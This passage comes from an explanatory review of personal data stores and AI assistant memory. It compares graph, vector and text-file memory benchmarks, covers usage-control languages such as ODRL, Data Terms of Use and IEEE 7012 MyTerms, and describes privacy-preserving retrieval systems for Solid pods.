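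The server would have much more to do. It would need a definition of which triples belong in each document and a way to check the rules for each one. It would also have to handle photos and PDFs better than ordinary graph databases do. Dedecker and colleagues present much of this as future work, and W3C's Linked Web Storage drafts are still based on files.

Angelo gives a good reason not to simply merge all the documents. Someone's name may change on their driving licence but not on their birth certificate. Before the change, both documents contain the same triple, so a merged graph would not show which document's triple to update. To avoid this, the graph must record the source of every triple.

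### Graphs, vector indexes and text files

Language models read plain text well, so a store could work without triples. It might keep notes in a text file, or use a vector index, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that software can find passages close in meaning to a question. Keyword search can also work. In *LMEB* (2026), a model that searched raw conversations with grep, a text search tool, found relevant passages better than vector indexes did, but used much more computing power.

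EpisTwin's experiment does not show whether a graph is better. Servedio and colleagues invented 71 records from seven apps, including 20 calendar events, 15 photos and 15 notes. They then wrote 100 questions, such as "Did Sarah Green call me before or after I arrived at work today?" Four AI models graded the answers from 1 to 5. The average grades ranged from 4.27 to 4.63, and 87% of the answers counted as positive after the team combined the votes. Two of the four models came from families that EpisTwin uses, but their grades were no higher than those of the other two.

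The larger problem is that the team tested no other system for comparison. Of the 100 questions, 63 needed data from only one app, and a current model could probably read all 71 records at once. The high grades show that the system works on a small collection, but they don't justify Servedio and colleagues' claim that the graph is responsible.

Other researchers did compare designs. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Does Memory Need Graphs?*, built a graph and a vector index from the same long chat histories and had GPT-4o answer questions with each. Du, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *IFCMemoryBench*, tested one agent with different kinds of memory on 143 questions about building projects. *MEME* (2026) tested six memory systems on 100 simulated histories. The table shows the share of correct answers. In the last two studies, the graph system is Graphiti and the vector index is Mem0, which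 stores short facts that a model has extracted.

| Test | Graph | Vector index | Text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, answering from the original conversations | 89.2% | 76.0% | not tested |
| Hu and colleagues, answering from extracted notes only | 69.0% | 75.2% | not tested |
| Du and colleagues | 21.0% | 32.4% | 24.5% |
| *MEME*, average of six tasks | 3% | 28% | 42% |
| *MEME*, listing a fact's successive values in order | 4% | 43% | 77% |
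| *MEME*, no longer reporting a deleted fact | 9% | 21% | 25% |

Graphiti's poor scores partly reflect that one program at its default settings, since Hu and colleagues' graph did well. In one case that *MEME* traces, Graphiti had stored a change, but its search returned only the old value. The ranking of the other designs can also change. When Du and colleagues switched the agent from Grok-4.3 to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which searched more persistently, the text file came out ahead.

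Sometimes no memory system is necessary. Du and colleagues' agent scored 83.2% when its prompt contained everything the user had written, but 44.1% when the prompt also included the assistant's replies. For a short, clean history, including all of it in the prompt may work best, but this gives the AI provider the whole history.

All the designs are bad at correcting facts that depend on other facts. *MEME* includes rules such as "if the health condition changes to high blood pressure, switch the medication", then changes the condition and asks about the medication. The six systems averaged 3% on these questions. A graph could store a dependency as a link, but according to *MEME*, extracting triples strips out the conditional wording.

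In a subset of 20 histories, letting Claude Opus 4.7 manage the text file raised the score on these questions to 32% and the score on deletion to 80%. However, it cost about 23 times as much, and exact recall fell from 95% to 60%. Using the same model with Graphiti did not improve Graphiti's results.

*MEME*'s deletion score measures whether an assistant stops mentioning a fact, which doesn't show that the fact has been deleted. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages, so deleting a message can leave copies of its content behind. It also reports that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the text of deleted memories into a history table. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user deletes the messages that mention living in Paris, but later messages still reveal the city.

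Servedio and colleagues claim that deleting a node in EpisTwin is "final and verifiable", but they did not test this. When the graph lacks a detail, EpisTwin goes back to the original photos, so if Alice deletes a triple but keeps the photo, the system may find the fact again. A record of each triple's source would help her delete everything that came from one photo or message, but such records do not require a graph. Zhang and colleagues tracked the source messages in all five of their designs, and one of Du and colleagues' text files cited the message behind each note.

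The best reason to build a graph is that permissions can be set on single facts. The glucose query separates readings from diagnoses without relying on a model's judgment. By contrast, Du and colleagues' agent received its whole text file as part of its instructions. A vector index can attach a permission to each passage, but one passage may mention both a reading and a diagnosis.

This advantage can conflict with accuracy. On LongMemEval, the set of chat histories behind the table's figures for Hu and colleagues, the graph beat the vector index only when it led the model back to the original conversations, and this held for longer histories too. On a second benchmark, HaluMem, the graph won by 63% to 56% from extracted notes alone when GPT-4o answered, but lost with a smaller model. Releasing the original conversations could break Alice's rule, because one in which she discusses her glucose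 will probably mention diabetes too. If her store releases only what is in the graph, it can enforce the rule, but that restriction lowered the graph's share of correct answers on LongMemEval by 20 percentage points.

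## How usage rules are written and stored with the data

A personal data store's access rules determine whether an online shop may read Alice's card number, but they stop applying once the shop has a copy. Usage control covers what the shop may do afterwards, such as charging the card for one order, passing the number to a payment company or keeping it for a year. A film rental that lets a customer play a downloaded file for only 48 hours is also an example of usage control.

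Akaichi (2022), in *Semantic Technology based Usage Control for Decentralized Systems*, attributes the term "usage control" to Park and Sandhu, whose research aimed to monitor digital goods continuously while people use them. A usage rule can permit or forbid an action, create an obligation, such as deleting the data by a certain date, or waive one. Akaichi divides the problem into a language for writing the rules, a mechanism for enforcing them and an interface for managing them. Solid supported only access control at that time, and its two rule formats, Web Access Control and Access Control Policy, still cover only who may read or change a file.

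### Sticky policies

A sticky policy is a set of usage rules attached to data, so that anyone who holds a copy also has the rules. Mont, Pearson and Bramhall proposed the idea in 2003. In their design, the data was sent encrypted, and a trusted third party released the key only to recipients who had committed to the rules. Once a recipient has decrypted the data, though, it can copy the data without the rules.

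Sticky policies also stay the same when the data changes. Suppose the shop combines Alice's address and payment details into an order history that leaves out her card number. An unchanged policy would still require bank-level security for the order history, and Alice would have to approve an exception whenever another app needed to read it. *Perennial Semantic Data Terms of Use for Decentralized Web* (Zhao and Zhao, 2024) therefore presents a policy language that lets software work out new rules for new data. That language is easier to follow after ODRL, which is more widely used.

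### ODRL and its profile for Solid

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) began in 2001 as a project led by Renato Iannella, according to Dublin Core, which maintains metadata standards. Its early versions dealt mainly with copyright. W3C made version 2.2 a standard on 15 February 2018, and a community group now maintains it. W3C (2026) reports that adoption is growing quickly in media, finance and "data spaces", where organisations exchange data under agreed rules.

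Suppose Alice, who has diabetes, lets a university study her glucose readings until the end of 2027. She could write this ODRL policy:

```
ex:glucosePolicy
  a odrl:Set ;
  odrl:permission [
    odrl:target     ex:glucoseReadings ;
    odrl:assignee   ex:university ;
    odrl:action     odrl:use ;
    odrl:constraint [
      odrl:leftOperand  odrl:purpose ;
      odrl:operator     odrl:isA ;
      odrl:rightOperand dpv:AcademicResearch ] ] ;
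  odrl:prohibition [
    odrl:target     ex:glucoseReadings ;
    odrl:assignee   ex:university ;
    odrl:action     odrl:sell ] ;
  odrl:obligation [
    odrl:target     ex:glucoseReadings ;
    odrl:assignee   ex:university ;
    odrl:action     odrl:delete ;
    odrl:constraint [
      odrl:leftOperand  odrl:dateTime ;
      odrl:operator     odrl:lteq ;
      odrl:rightOperand "2027-12-31"^^xsd:date ] ] .
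```

The permission covers only academic research. The prohibition rules out selling the readings, and the obligation requires the university to delete them by the deadline. The term for the purpose comes from the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), a public list of terms for kinds of personal data, purposes and ways of processing data.

Esteves, Pandit and Rodríguez-Doncel published a profile of ODRL for Solid in 2021. A profile adapts a general standard to one field, here by adding terms for recording consent. The Solid profile combines ODRL with DPV, so a rule for a pod can specify the kind of data and the purpose as well as the requester and the operation. The profile is a research proposal, and the Solid specifications do not require servers to support it. In *ODRL*, Champin and Wenning (2026) still listed privacy rules in Solid among the language's challenges.

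ODRL lacks an agreed procedure for evaluating a policy, so if the university's request doesn't state a purpose, one program might refuse it and another might ask for more information. In January 2026, W3C's community group was still working on formal semantics, an exact definition of what each rule means. Iannella (2026) sets out a roadmap to ODRL 3, beginning with a proposal for a new working group at W3C's October meeting in Dublin. Version 3 would use new addresses for its terms, so people would have to convert existing policies.

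Zhao and Zhao object that ODRL mainly describes what others may do with the data. It has no established way for an application to state how it will use each piece of data and who else will receive it. They mention the Solid profile as an attempt to fix this, with an uncertain outcome. Without such a statement, Alice has to decide whether she trusts an app before she can write a rule that allows it.

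### Alice buys shoes

In Zhao and Zhao's language, Data Terms of Use, the data owner and the application's developer each write policies, and a program called a reasoner compares them. For example, Alice wants to buy shoes through an app called HappyShop, which needs her shoe size, delivery address and payment details. She writes a policy for each, and Bob, the app's developer, writes one for HappyShop. Alice can reuse her policies with other shops, and Bob can reuse his with other customers.

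Alice's policy for her payment details contains a security tag, two allowed purposes and a ban on DuckPay, a payment company she dislikes. Each rule refers to attributes, which are facts about the data with a name, a class and a value. One attribute records that the data contains payment details. In simplified notation, the ban looks like this:

```
ex:noDuckPay
  a dtou:Prohibition ;
  dtou:mode                 dtou:Use ;
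  dtou:activation_condition [ dtou:app_name ex:duckPay ] ;
  dtou:validity_binding     ex:containsPaymentDetails .
```

The activation condition makes the ban apply when the app is DuckPay. The last line binds the ban to the attribute about payment details, so the ban lasts only as long as that attribute does. Alice binds the security tag and the two purposes to the same attribute.

Bob's policy has a section for each input that HappyShop reads. The section for payment details gives the data's location, the security level HappyShop promises, the purpose, and any other company that will receive the data.

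| Alice's rule for her payment details | HappyShop's declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The application must meet the "banking" security level | It promises the "banking" level | No conflict |
| Allowed purposes are making a payment and verifying ownership | It will only make a payment | No conflict |
| DuckPay may not use the data, directly or indirectly | It will send the data to GoodPay | No conflict |

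### Checking whether the policies agree

The reasoner's main task is the conformance check, which produces the results in the table. For each input, let R be the security tags that the data requires and P the tags that the application promises. Let E be the purposes that the application declares, together with any quality it expects of the data (its "integrity"), and let T be the purposes and qualities listed in the data's policy. The use conforms when:

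```
R ⊆ P
E ⊆ T
no prohibition matches the user, the application and its purpose,
  or a downstream recipient and its purpose
```

The first line means that the application promises everything the data's policy requires, and the second means that the policy lists everything the application declares or expects. For example, an application that uses laboratory results might accept only results that a laboratory has confirmed. If HappyShop used DuckPay instead of GoodPay, the third condition would fail even though Alice never deals with DuckPay directly.

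The reasoner treats missing information as a "no", so the check fails if HappyShop's policy doesn't mention banking security. But if the purpose is missing, the purpose check passes, because an empty set E is always a subset of T. A prohibition that depends on the purpose also wouldn't match. A server that relied on this check would therefore have to reject applications that declare no purpose.

### Finding obligations

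In the obligation check, the reasoner lists the duties that a particular use creates. Alice's policy for her shoe size requires any application that uses it for research to email her. If an application declares a research purpose, the reasoner returns the duty and her email address, which her policy stores as an attribute. The application must then send the email. If a duty has to be carried out by a person, the application must show it to the user.

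This example shows that a policy can reveal personal data, since an application that requested only a shoe size also received an email address. A ban can be just as revealing if an application can read it, for instance when a patient forbids a particular clinic to see her records. The reasoner could limit this by returning only the conflicts and duties that concern the application making the request.

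### Working out rules for new data

The reasoner's third task, policy derivation, takes place when an application writes new data back to the store. For example, HappyShop saves an order history made from the delivery address and the payment details. The reasoner starts with the rules for both inputs and then applies the changes Bob has declared, which can delete or edit attributes. Bob's policy deletes only the attribute recording that the data contains payment details, because the order history leaves them out.

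All of Alice's payment rules depended on that attribute, so they disappear from the history's policy. Rules for her address remain unless they also depended on the deleted attribute. TotalAcc, an accounting app, no longer has to promise banking security to read the history. DuckPay can also read the history if the address rules allow it. If Alice objected to DuckPay knowing anything about her purchases, she should not have bound the ban to the payment details.

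The reasoner also drops a duty if the new policy no longer contains an attribute that the duty needs. The duty to email Alice uses her address as an argument, so an application that deletes the attribute with her email address also removes the duty to write to her.

Deleting allowed purposes, by contrast, makes the policy stricter. If none remain, the set T contains no purposes, and any application that declares one fails the second condition. On a literal reading of the rules in Zhao and Zhao's appendix, TotalAcc could declare accounting as its purpose only if the address policy allowed accounting. Alice's shoe-size policy has the same problem because it creates a duty for research without listing research as an allowed purpose. A research app would therefore fail the conformance check, and Alice would need to add that purpose before the duty could take effect.

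### A test on a laptop

Zhao and Zhao added their reasoner to version 6.0 of Community Solid Server, an open-source server for pods. An application registers its policy with the server, requests a conformance check before using the data, and later requests the obligations. When the application saves new data, the server derives a policy for it and stores the policy beside the data. The prototype returns the results of the conformance check to the application, which can show them to the user. Zhao and Zhao intend a full version to refuse requests that conflict with a policy and requests for data that has no policy, so an application that skipped the derivation step could not use the data it had saved.

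To measure speed, the researchers generated random policies and ran the server on a consumer laptop with 16 GB of memory. They increased one kind of term at a time from 10 to 1,000, keeping most others at 10, and ran each workload ten times. For most kinds of term, the time grew no faster than in proportion to the number of terms. For comparison, they cite an earlier study that found 131 statements in Facebook's privacy policy, 190 in Zynga's and 75 in AOL's.

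Conformance checks timed out when an application had many inputs, purposes or integrity expectations. Most of the time went into comparing the application's expectations with the data's tags (the second condition above). The reverse comparison, for security tags, did not slow down in this way, which suggests the bottleneck is in the reasoning software rather than the language. Checking time grew faster than proportionally only with the number of inputs. The server also ran out of memory during policy derivation, so the tests stopped at 500 outputs in one case and at 600 deletions for each of ten outputs in another. Few real applications would approach either figure.

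Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because an application needs these checks only a few times. Zhao and Zhao leave for later work the harder questions of whether the language can express what people want and whether people can understand it. They also leave open how Alice would write her policies. She is unlikely to bind tags to attributes by hand, so other software would have to do it for her.

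### The application's policy is only a declaration

The reasoner compares two documents but cannot verify that the application's document is true. Bob could declare GoodPay as the recipient and send the card number to DuckPay, and the conformance check would still find no conflict. Automatic derivation spares Alice some decisions, but it also lets applications remove her rules through false declarations. If an application declared that it had deleted the payment details but left the card number in the order history, the reasoner would remove Alice's rules from that record, and the next application could read the number without promising banking security.

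Other parts of the design also rely on the developer. The application's policy gives a downstream recipient's name and purpose but need not state the recipient's security level. Zhao and Zhao expect the developer to make sure that GoodPay protects the data as well as HappyShop promised to. The reasoner derives policies only for data that an application saves to the store, so if HappyShop keeps its own order history, as shops normally do, that copy gets no derived policy.

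A declaration still lets Alice identify honest applications she would not want to use, such as one whose developer openly lists DuckPay. If she later discovers a problem, she can compare the written declaration with what the company did. Making it harder to lie in a declaration requires protected hardware, audits or something similar, which Data Terms of Use does not provide.

### Different names for the same purpose

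Both sides also have to use the same terms. In Zhao and Zhao's example, Alice's policy allows the purpose `make-payment`, while their description of HappyShop's policy uses `making-payment`. Zhao and Zhao call the two policies compatible, but a program that compares terms exactly would report a conflict unless someone had recorded that the two terms mean the same thing. The film vocabulary discussed earlier contained a similar slip.

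Data Terms of Use needs five kinds of shared terms. Zhao and Zhao suggest that data owners or intermediaries supply them, each with its own web address so that two developers can tell whether they mean the same term. DPV already gives its terms such addresses and arranges its purposes in a hierarchy. If Alice allows research, a reasoner that uses the hierarchy can accept an app that declares academic research without a separate rule.

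Shared terms can still be too broad. "Service delivery" might cover storing Alice's chats, using them to personalise answers and testing new features on them, depending on what the company counts as its service. W3C's community group has a draft ODRL profile with a vocabulary for AI, which might help people let a model read a document but not train on it. Companies would still have to agree on what each term covers.

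### Turning privacy policies into machine-readable ones

Few companies publish rules that a program can check, so Alice's software would usually have only a long privacy notice to compare with her policy. In *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies*, Zhao, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025) used language models to convert such notices into graphs of data practices. For each line, a model looks for kinds of data, purposes, parties and actions such as collecting or sharing. It then matches the data and purposes to DPV terms and works out which items belong together. Each practice in the graph is linked to the original text, and other software can translate the graph into ODRL or Data Terms of Use.

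Two law graduates spent 1,269 minutes annotating ten privacy policies to test the models. The table gives F1 scores for the model that did best on each task when there was something to find.

| Task | Lines with something to find | All lines |
|---|---|---|
| Finding kinds of data | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Matching data to DPV terms | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Finding purposes | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Matching purposes to DPV terms | 0.56 | 0.93 |
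| Finding actions | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Finding the parties | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Linking the items | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that most scores for all lines are about 0.9 or higher, but these scores are inflated by the many lines that contain nothing relevant, where a model does well by returning nothing. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, scored 0.82 at finding actions across all lines but 0.00 on the lines that contained any. The scores for lines with relevant content are a better guide to whether the converted policy would be right about a particular practice. However, they cover each step separately, and a usable rule needs the data, purpose, party and action all to be correct.

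The weak results for parties matter most to Alice's DuckPay ban, which works only if the software can identify who receives the data. The models rarely invented kinds of data or purposes, but they more often reported a party where the annotators saw none. People also find this task hard. The two graduates' agreement on how to classify the data rose from 55% in the first round to 85% in the third. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

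Converting a policy into a graph costs about $2.20, compared with the $10 to $20 that Zhao and colleagues estimate for human annotators. They converted the policies of 100 of the most visited websites and published the graphs, which contain about 11,800 data practices. Sharing the graphs makes sense because a policy needs converting again only when the company changes it.

*LADFA* (Yuan, Matyunin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, with a collection of reference material to consult, to extract data flows from the privacy policies of ten apps for internet-connected cars. Three of the researchers rated the output, and the average scores for most tasks were between 6 and 7 out of 7. They agreed with each other 82% of the time about kinds of data and 86% about data flows. But they were rating their own system without a reference set of correct answers, and raters working this way are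 more likely to notice wrong flows than missing ones. In a separate test that the paper cites, language models answered 85.2% of questions about privacy policies correctly, while ordinary readers answered 63% correctly.

Even a perfect conversion would only reproduce what the company wrote. PoliCheck, an earlier tool that Yuan and colleagues describe, compared mobile apps' privacy policies with the data the apps handled. This approach can expose a false declaration, at least for data that leaves the user's phone, but it is much harder to apply to what a company does on its own servers.

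### IEEE 7012 and personal privacy terms

Instead of accepting the company's policy, Alice could also ask the company to sign hers. IEEE 7012, a standard for machine-readable privacy terms that its promoters call MyTerms, is based on this idea. It covers agreements between individuals and websites, applications or AI agents. IEEE (2026), the engineering association, lists it as an active standard, approved on 4 November 2025 and published on 20 January 2026.

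Alice's software offers the company one agreement from a short public list kept by a neutral nonprofit, much as an artist picks a Creative Commons licence. The company can accept, propose one alternative from the list or refuse. If they agree, both sides sign and keep identical copies. The IEEE standard (2026) lists pods among the places where people can keep these contracts, so Alice's store could hold them beside her data. Her software also records refusals, and a company that refuses may not shut her out of free or public services.

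MyData Global's *MyData, on MyTerms* (2026) describes five agreements available at launch. The default allows a company to use only the data it needs to deliver its service. The others cover data portability, AI training and deployment, projects for the public good, and sharing what one intends to buy. These agreements are far simpler than Data Terms of Use, which makes them easier to use but much less precise. Alice can't use them to ban DuckPay or to treat her health data differently from her shoe size, because they do not specify the data.

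An annex to the standard gives non-binding sample terms. The sample for AI training covers a one-off contribution of data and forbids tracking, profiling and sharing with others. One of the annex's general principles is that the company deletes all personal data when an agreement ends, unless the law requires otherwise. Deleting the data would not undo any training already done with it, so Alice would need to agree with the company on how to handle this before she contributed.

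The samples also define their symbols inconsistently, which a machine-readable standard should avoid. In the text, a tick in the table of terms means that an activity is permitted and a circle means that it is obligatory, but in the key under the table, a tick means "required" and a circle means "optional". A developer who followed the key would conclude that the agreement requires analytics and tracking, when it only permits them. The sample ODRL policy also gives permissions priority over conflicting prohibitions, whereas Access Control Policy gives priority to denials. No rules conflict in that sample, but a developer who copied the setting into a longer policy could weaken a ban without noticing.

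IEEE argues that a signed contract creates obligations for both sides, whereas websites can ignore browser requests such as Do Not Track, a setting that asked them not to track the user. W3C's Do Not Track group disbanded in 2019. Getting companies to sign a contract is difficult, however. MyData Global notes that they may not respond, in which case the software records the lack of response.

*MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026) is a draft technical procedure for offering and signing the agreements. The company publishes the agreements it supports and those it requires, and Alice's software compares them with her choices. If she wants service delivery only and the company also requires analytics, the software must tell her to sign the looser agreement to continue, which leaves her in nearly the same position as somebody facing a cookie banner. At all three of the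 draft's security levels, the user trusts the company to keep its word, because even the strongest level proves only that the parties signed and that nobody has altered the text. The draft, dated May 2026, was one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and was due to expire on 21 November 2026.

Adoption is at an early stage. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* describes a follow-up project to put the standard into use, with plans for training, certification and pilots. MyData Global plans to provide software for individuals, a trust mark and a register of organisations that accept the terms.

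A law could have given companies a stronger reason to respond. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed Article 88b, which would have required websites and online services to respect privacy choices that people express through their own software. Searls reports in *Hey Europe* (2026) that the presidency of the EU's Council removed it from the draft in June 2026, citing technical difficulties and doubts about the evidence. Searls chaired the IEEE working group and has campaigned to keep the article. In September, while the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision in the European Parliament, nineteen organisations, businesses and academics called for the article's return.

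## How an AI assistant reads from a personal store

Access and usage rules determine whether an assistant may have a piece of Alice's data. To answer a question, software must find the few relevant documents and place them in a model's input, and each program involved has access to part of the data. In *SocialGenPod*, Vizgirda, Zhao and Goel (2024) describe a prototype that keeps these programs separate, which makes it easier to work out who can see what. They knew of no earlier work that combined retrieval-augmented generation with Solid pods.

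### A question about Alice's notes

Alice keeps notes on a project in her pod. Her colleague Bob has a question about the project, and she wants an assistant to answer it so they can skip a meeting. She lets a retrieval service, which searches documents, read her notes, and she lets Bob query them through it.

Bob opens a chat app and logs in with his Solid account. He picks a retrieval service and a language model service, or reuses his earlier settings, and enters the location of Alice's notes. Either service can run on a company's servers or on someone's own computer.

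When Bob types his question, the app passes it to the retrieval service with proof of his identity. The service selects the notes closest in meaning to the question. The language model service receives those notes, the question and the conversation so far, and its model writes an answer. The app shows Bob the answer and saves the exchange in his pod. He can switch models mid-conversation because the app can send the new model everything that came before.

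| Party | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Alice's pod host | All her notes, and the retrieval service's requests for them |
| Retrieval service | Bob's question and every note it may read |
| Language model service | Bob's question, the conversation so far and the selected notes |
| Chat app | Bob's settings and conversations |
| Bob's pod host | Bob's saved settings and conversations |
| Bob | The answers |

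With ChatGPT, one company would see all of this. In the prototype, the company that runs the model can't open anyone's pod, but after a hundred questions it will have received a good part of Alice's notes. Vizgirda and colleagues expect services to delete what they receive, though the prototype doesn't force them to. They suggest that pod hosts also offer retrieval, since Alice already trusts her host with the notes.

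Bob is supposed to learn from the notes without getting copies of them. Whether this works depends on where the app runs. The design lets Bob run the app himself, and if the selected notes pass through it on their way to the model, he can presumably read them.

### Search and copying

Solid servers could not search documents by meaning or rank them by keyword. SocialGenPod's retrieval service therefore copied the documents and searched the copies, so Alice had to trust it with all her notes even if Bob's question concerned only one. Leading models were too large to run on ordinary computers, so the selected notes usually had to go to a company that ran the model.

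DIKE-Chat, a 2025 system, did not solve either problem. In *Decentralized Generative AI Framework with Solid*, Adi, Anggita and Kurniawan describe an app that loads data from the user's pod into a cache, which the chosen model uses as reference material. They do not describe any similarity search, and the models run at outside companies. The system does improve the record of each chat by saving every message to the pod as triples that include the time, the session and the model that wrote it, so a user could later check which model produced a piece of advice.

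Adi and colleagues' evaluation provides little evidence about how DIKE-Chat handles private data. They asked five questions on public transport, such as its benefits and challenges in modern cities, which a model could answer without data from anyone's pod. DIKE-Chat sent each question to a different model and averaged 4.8 out of 5 for relevance, against 5.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In a test of longer conversations, DIKE-Chat matched GPT-3.5 on relevance, completeness and range of perspectives, but scored 3 for coherence against GPT-3.5's 5. Users also noticed that the style changed when the model changed. A person can keep the same history while changing models, but the conversation may become less consistent.

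The limit on computing power has eased since 2024. Small models can now do some of the work on a person's own device, such as summarising pages or finding private details in a message, and two of the systems below rely on this.

### The Human Context Protocol

If the store could search its own contents, an assistant would not need a copy of them. This is part of the idea behind the Human Context Protocol, which Shah, South and colleagues proposed in *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (December 2025). *Position*, the version accepted for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that robust personalisation will require such a protocol. South also co-wrote the proposal for delegation tokens described earlier.

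Companies now mostly infer people's preferences from their behaviour and keep the results to themselves. Shah and colleagues argue that language models make it practical for people to state their preferences instead, because a model can use a preference written in ordinary words. A user could write "I like quiet restaurants and I don't eat pork" once, and every assistant the user allows could read it. The user could limit each assistant to some of these preferences and withdraw its access later. The researchers built a working prototype, but the paper is mainly an argument for the approach.

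Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* describes a server that sits between an assistant such as ChatGPT and whatever software stores the user's memories. The server gives the assistant three tools. Schema definition shows how the preferences are organised, preference search finds the relevant ones, and preference update changes them. If Alice asked for a restaurant recommendation, the assistant could look up the available categories, search for her food preferences and, if she mentioned that she had become a vegetarian, record the change. The server does not depend on how the assistant or the memory software works, so Alice could replace one and keep the other.

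*The Future of Personal AI* (2026), Stanford HAI's report on a March 2026 workshop at Stanford, attributes the slow adoption of Solid-style pods to the difficulty of hosting them, the shortage of mature apps and weak support for permissions in natural language. In the proposed design, each entry in the store has a date, a source, a category and a level of confidence. A policy service checks which categories a requester may read. A "context router" then selects the entries needed for the request and removes unrelated details, and a log records every access and change.

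The categories matter because a preference written in plain words can contain several kinds of information. Alice might write "no sugary desserts, because of my diabetes", and the software might file this under food. A restaurant app with permission to read food preferences would then learn her diagnosis unless the router removed the second half of the sentence. The earlier glucose query avoids this problem because the diagnosis is a separate triple, but few people would want to write their preferences as triples.

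Stanford HAI also wants stores to distinguish what people state from what models infer, and to let people see and correct the inferences. Otherwise, mistakes could spread to every app that reads the store. One example in the report is a child's vaccination record that lists a flu shot from October 2026, eight months after the record was last updated.

### Releasing less

Data minimisation means giving a requester only the data that a task needs. A store can do this by selecting entries, as the context router does, or by replacing details with more general ones or with labels that hide them. The software that does this has to read the full data first. Stanford HAI notes that most memory systems use cloud models for this kind of filtering, so the data leaves the user's control before the software removes anything.

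Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *Puda*, tested how much personalisation survives when a person shares more general data. Their system includes a browser extension that records the pages a person visits. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, summarises each page and extracts keywords. The user can then share one of three levels of detail:

- The browsing history contains addresses, titles and summaries of the pages.
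- The keywords leave out the pages but may include a place name or a medical condition.
- The categories come from a fixed list, so no unexpected name can appear among them.

The team created 20 fictional residents of Japan and had eight people browse the web in their roles. A travel-planning agent then proposed trips for each resident, using different amounts of data. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the plans from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the resident's preferences, how novel they were and how well the agent justified them.

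| Data shared with the travel planner | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 |
| Profile only (name, birth date, gender, address) | 3.30 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 26 | 3.73 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 256 | 3.96 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 810 | 4.20 |
| Profile and keywords (best setting) | 4.27 |
| Profile and browsing history with long summaries | 4.32 |

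Maeda and colleagues emphasise that the 810 categories achieved 97.2% of the grade for the full history. That figure overstates the result, since sharing nothing achieves 53% by the same calculation. A fairer comparison measures improvement over the profile alone, which every condition except "nothing" included. By that measure, the categories provided about 88% of the improvement that the full history did. For travel planning this is still a good trade-off, and the categories also needed much less processing. The full history had its clearest advantage in justifying a suggestion, because the agent could point to pages the person had read.

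The privacy benefit is harder to judge because the researchers ranked the levels by how they were designed and did not test what an outsider could learn from each. Even the most private level included the person's name, birth date and address, which a travel planner hardly needs to suggest a destination. A category can also be sensitive itself. If the list includes diabetes, choosing from it won't hide Alice's condition.

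The grades are only a rough guide to what people would like. Gemini 2.5 Flash both ran the travel planner and graded it, and its grades correlated moderately with those of eight human graders (0.45 to 0.53). The prototype also fell short of the design in two ways. It had no permission checks, and it used GPT-5 nano, a cloud model, to choose the categories, which required giving that model the detailed history. The researchers expect small models to take over this step.

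### Hiding details behind labels

General categories don't help when an assistant needs an exact detail later. If Alice wants it to remember her doctor's email address, storing only the category "health" isn't enough. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps such details on the device and lets a cloud service manage the rest of the memory.

A small model on Alice's device finds the private details in her message and replaces each one with a numbered label for its type, such as EMAIL_1. The device keeps a table that matches the labels to the original values. The cloud service stores and searches the labelled text, and its model might answer, "Your doctor's address is EMAIL_1." The device replaces the label with the real address before Alice sees the answer.

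Chen and colleagues sort information into four levels. The lowest contains ordinary preferences, which stay visible. The second contains details that could identify someone, the third contains sensitive matters such as health and finances, and the fourth contains passwords and other secrets that a thief could use immediately. Alice can hide all three upper levels or only the most sensitive ones.

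To measure how much hiding data reduces accuracy, the team tested three memory systems with 615 questions about invented conversations. The table shows the share of correct answers when the device hid all three upper levels.

| Protection | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
| Labels that give the type | 64.1% | 67.9% | 37.9% |
| Labels that do not give the type | 58.7% | 63.9% | 33.9% |
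| Asterisks, with nothing restored | 38.7% | 26.8% | 21.6% |

Labels with types lower scores by at most 1.3 percentage points here and 1.6 on a second set of conversations. The type helps because the cloud model can tell that EMAIL_1 answers a question about an email address. The method depends heavily on the program that finds the details. When GPT-5.2 was used to find them, Mem0's score fell from 67.9% to 32.2%.

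The best detection model has four billion parameters and had an F1 score of 86%, against 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model in the test. It scored 94% on the second set of conversations, which contained far fewer private details. It took between half a second and two seconds per message on a data centre processor, so these times do not show how fast it would run on a phone.

An F1 score of 86% means some private details still reach the cloud. Chen and colleagues define the risk as the chance that an attacker recovers a detail from what the cloud receives, but they measure only how well the model detects details. They did not try to guess hidden values from the surrounding text, which is how Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the deleted secrets in the test described earlier. Hiding a value also limits tasks that depend on it. If the device replaces Alice's glucose reading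 with a label, the cloud model can store and retrieve the label but can't determine whether the reading is too high.

### Assistants that act

An assistant that books a table or orders groceries has to give data to others as well as read it. *Towards Computer-Using Personal Agents* (Bonatti, Domingue and colleagues, 2025) proposes connecting agents that operate a web browser to the user's personal knowledge graph. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser-operating agent, made users type in their own login and payment details. With a graph and machine-readable rules, an agent could fill in some of these details itself in situations the user had chosen.

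In one example, Sam is pre-diabetic and is cooking Thai food for Jane, who is allergic to shellfish. Sam's agent checks his calendar to see how much time he has to cook and compares recipes with the glucose limit his doctor set. It then sends the candidate recipes to Jane's agent, which advises against those with coriander because Jane hates it. Jane's agent can help without releasing a full list of her likes and dislikes. Sam's agent orders the ingredients after he confirms.

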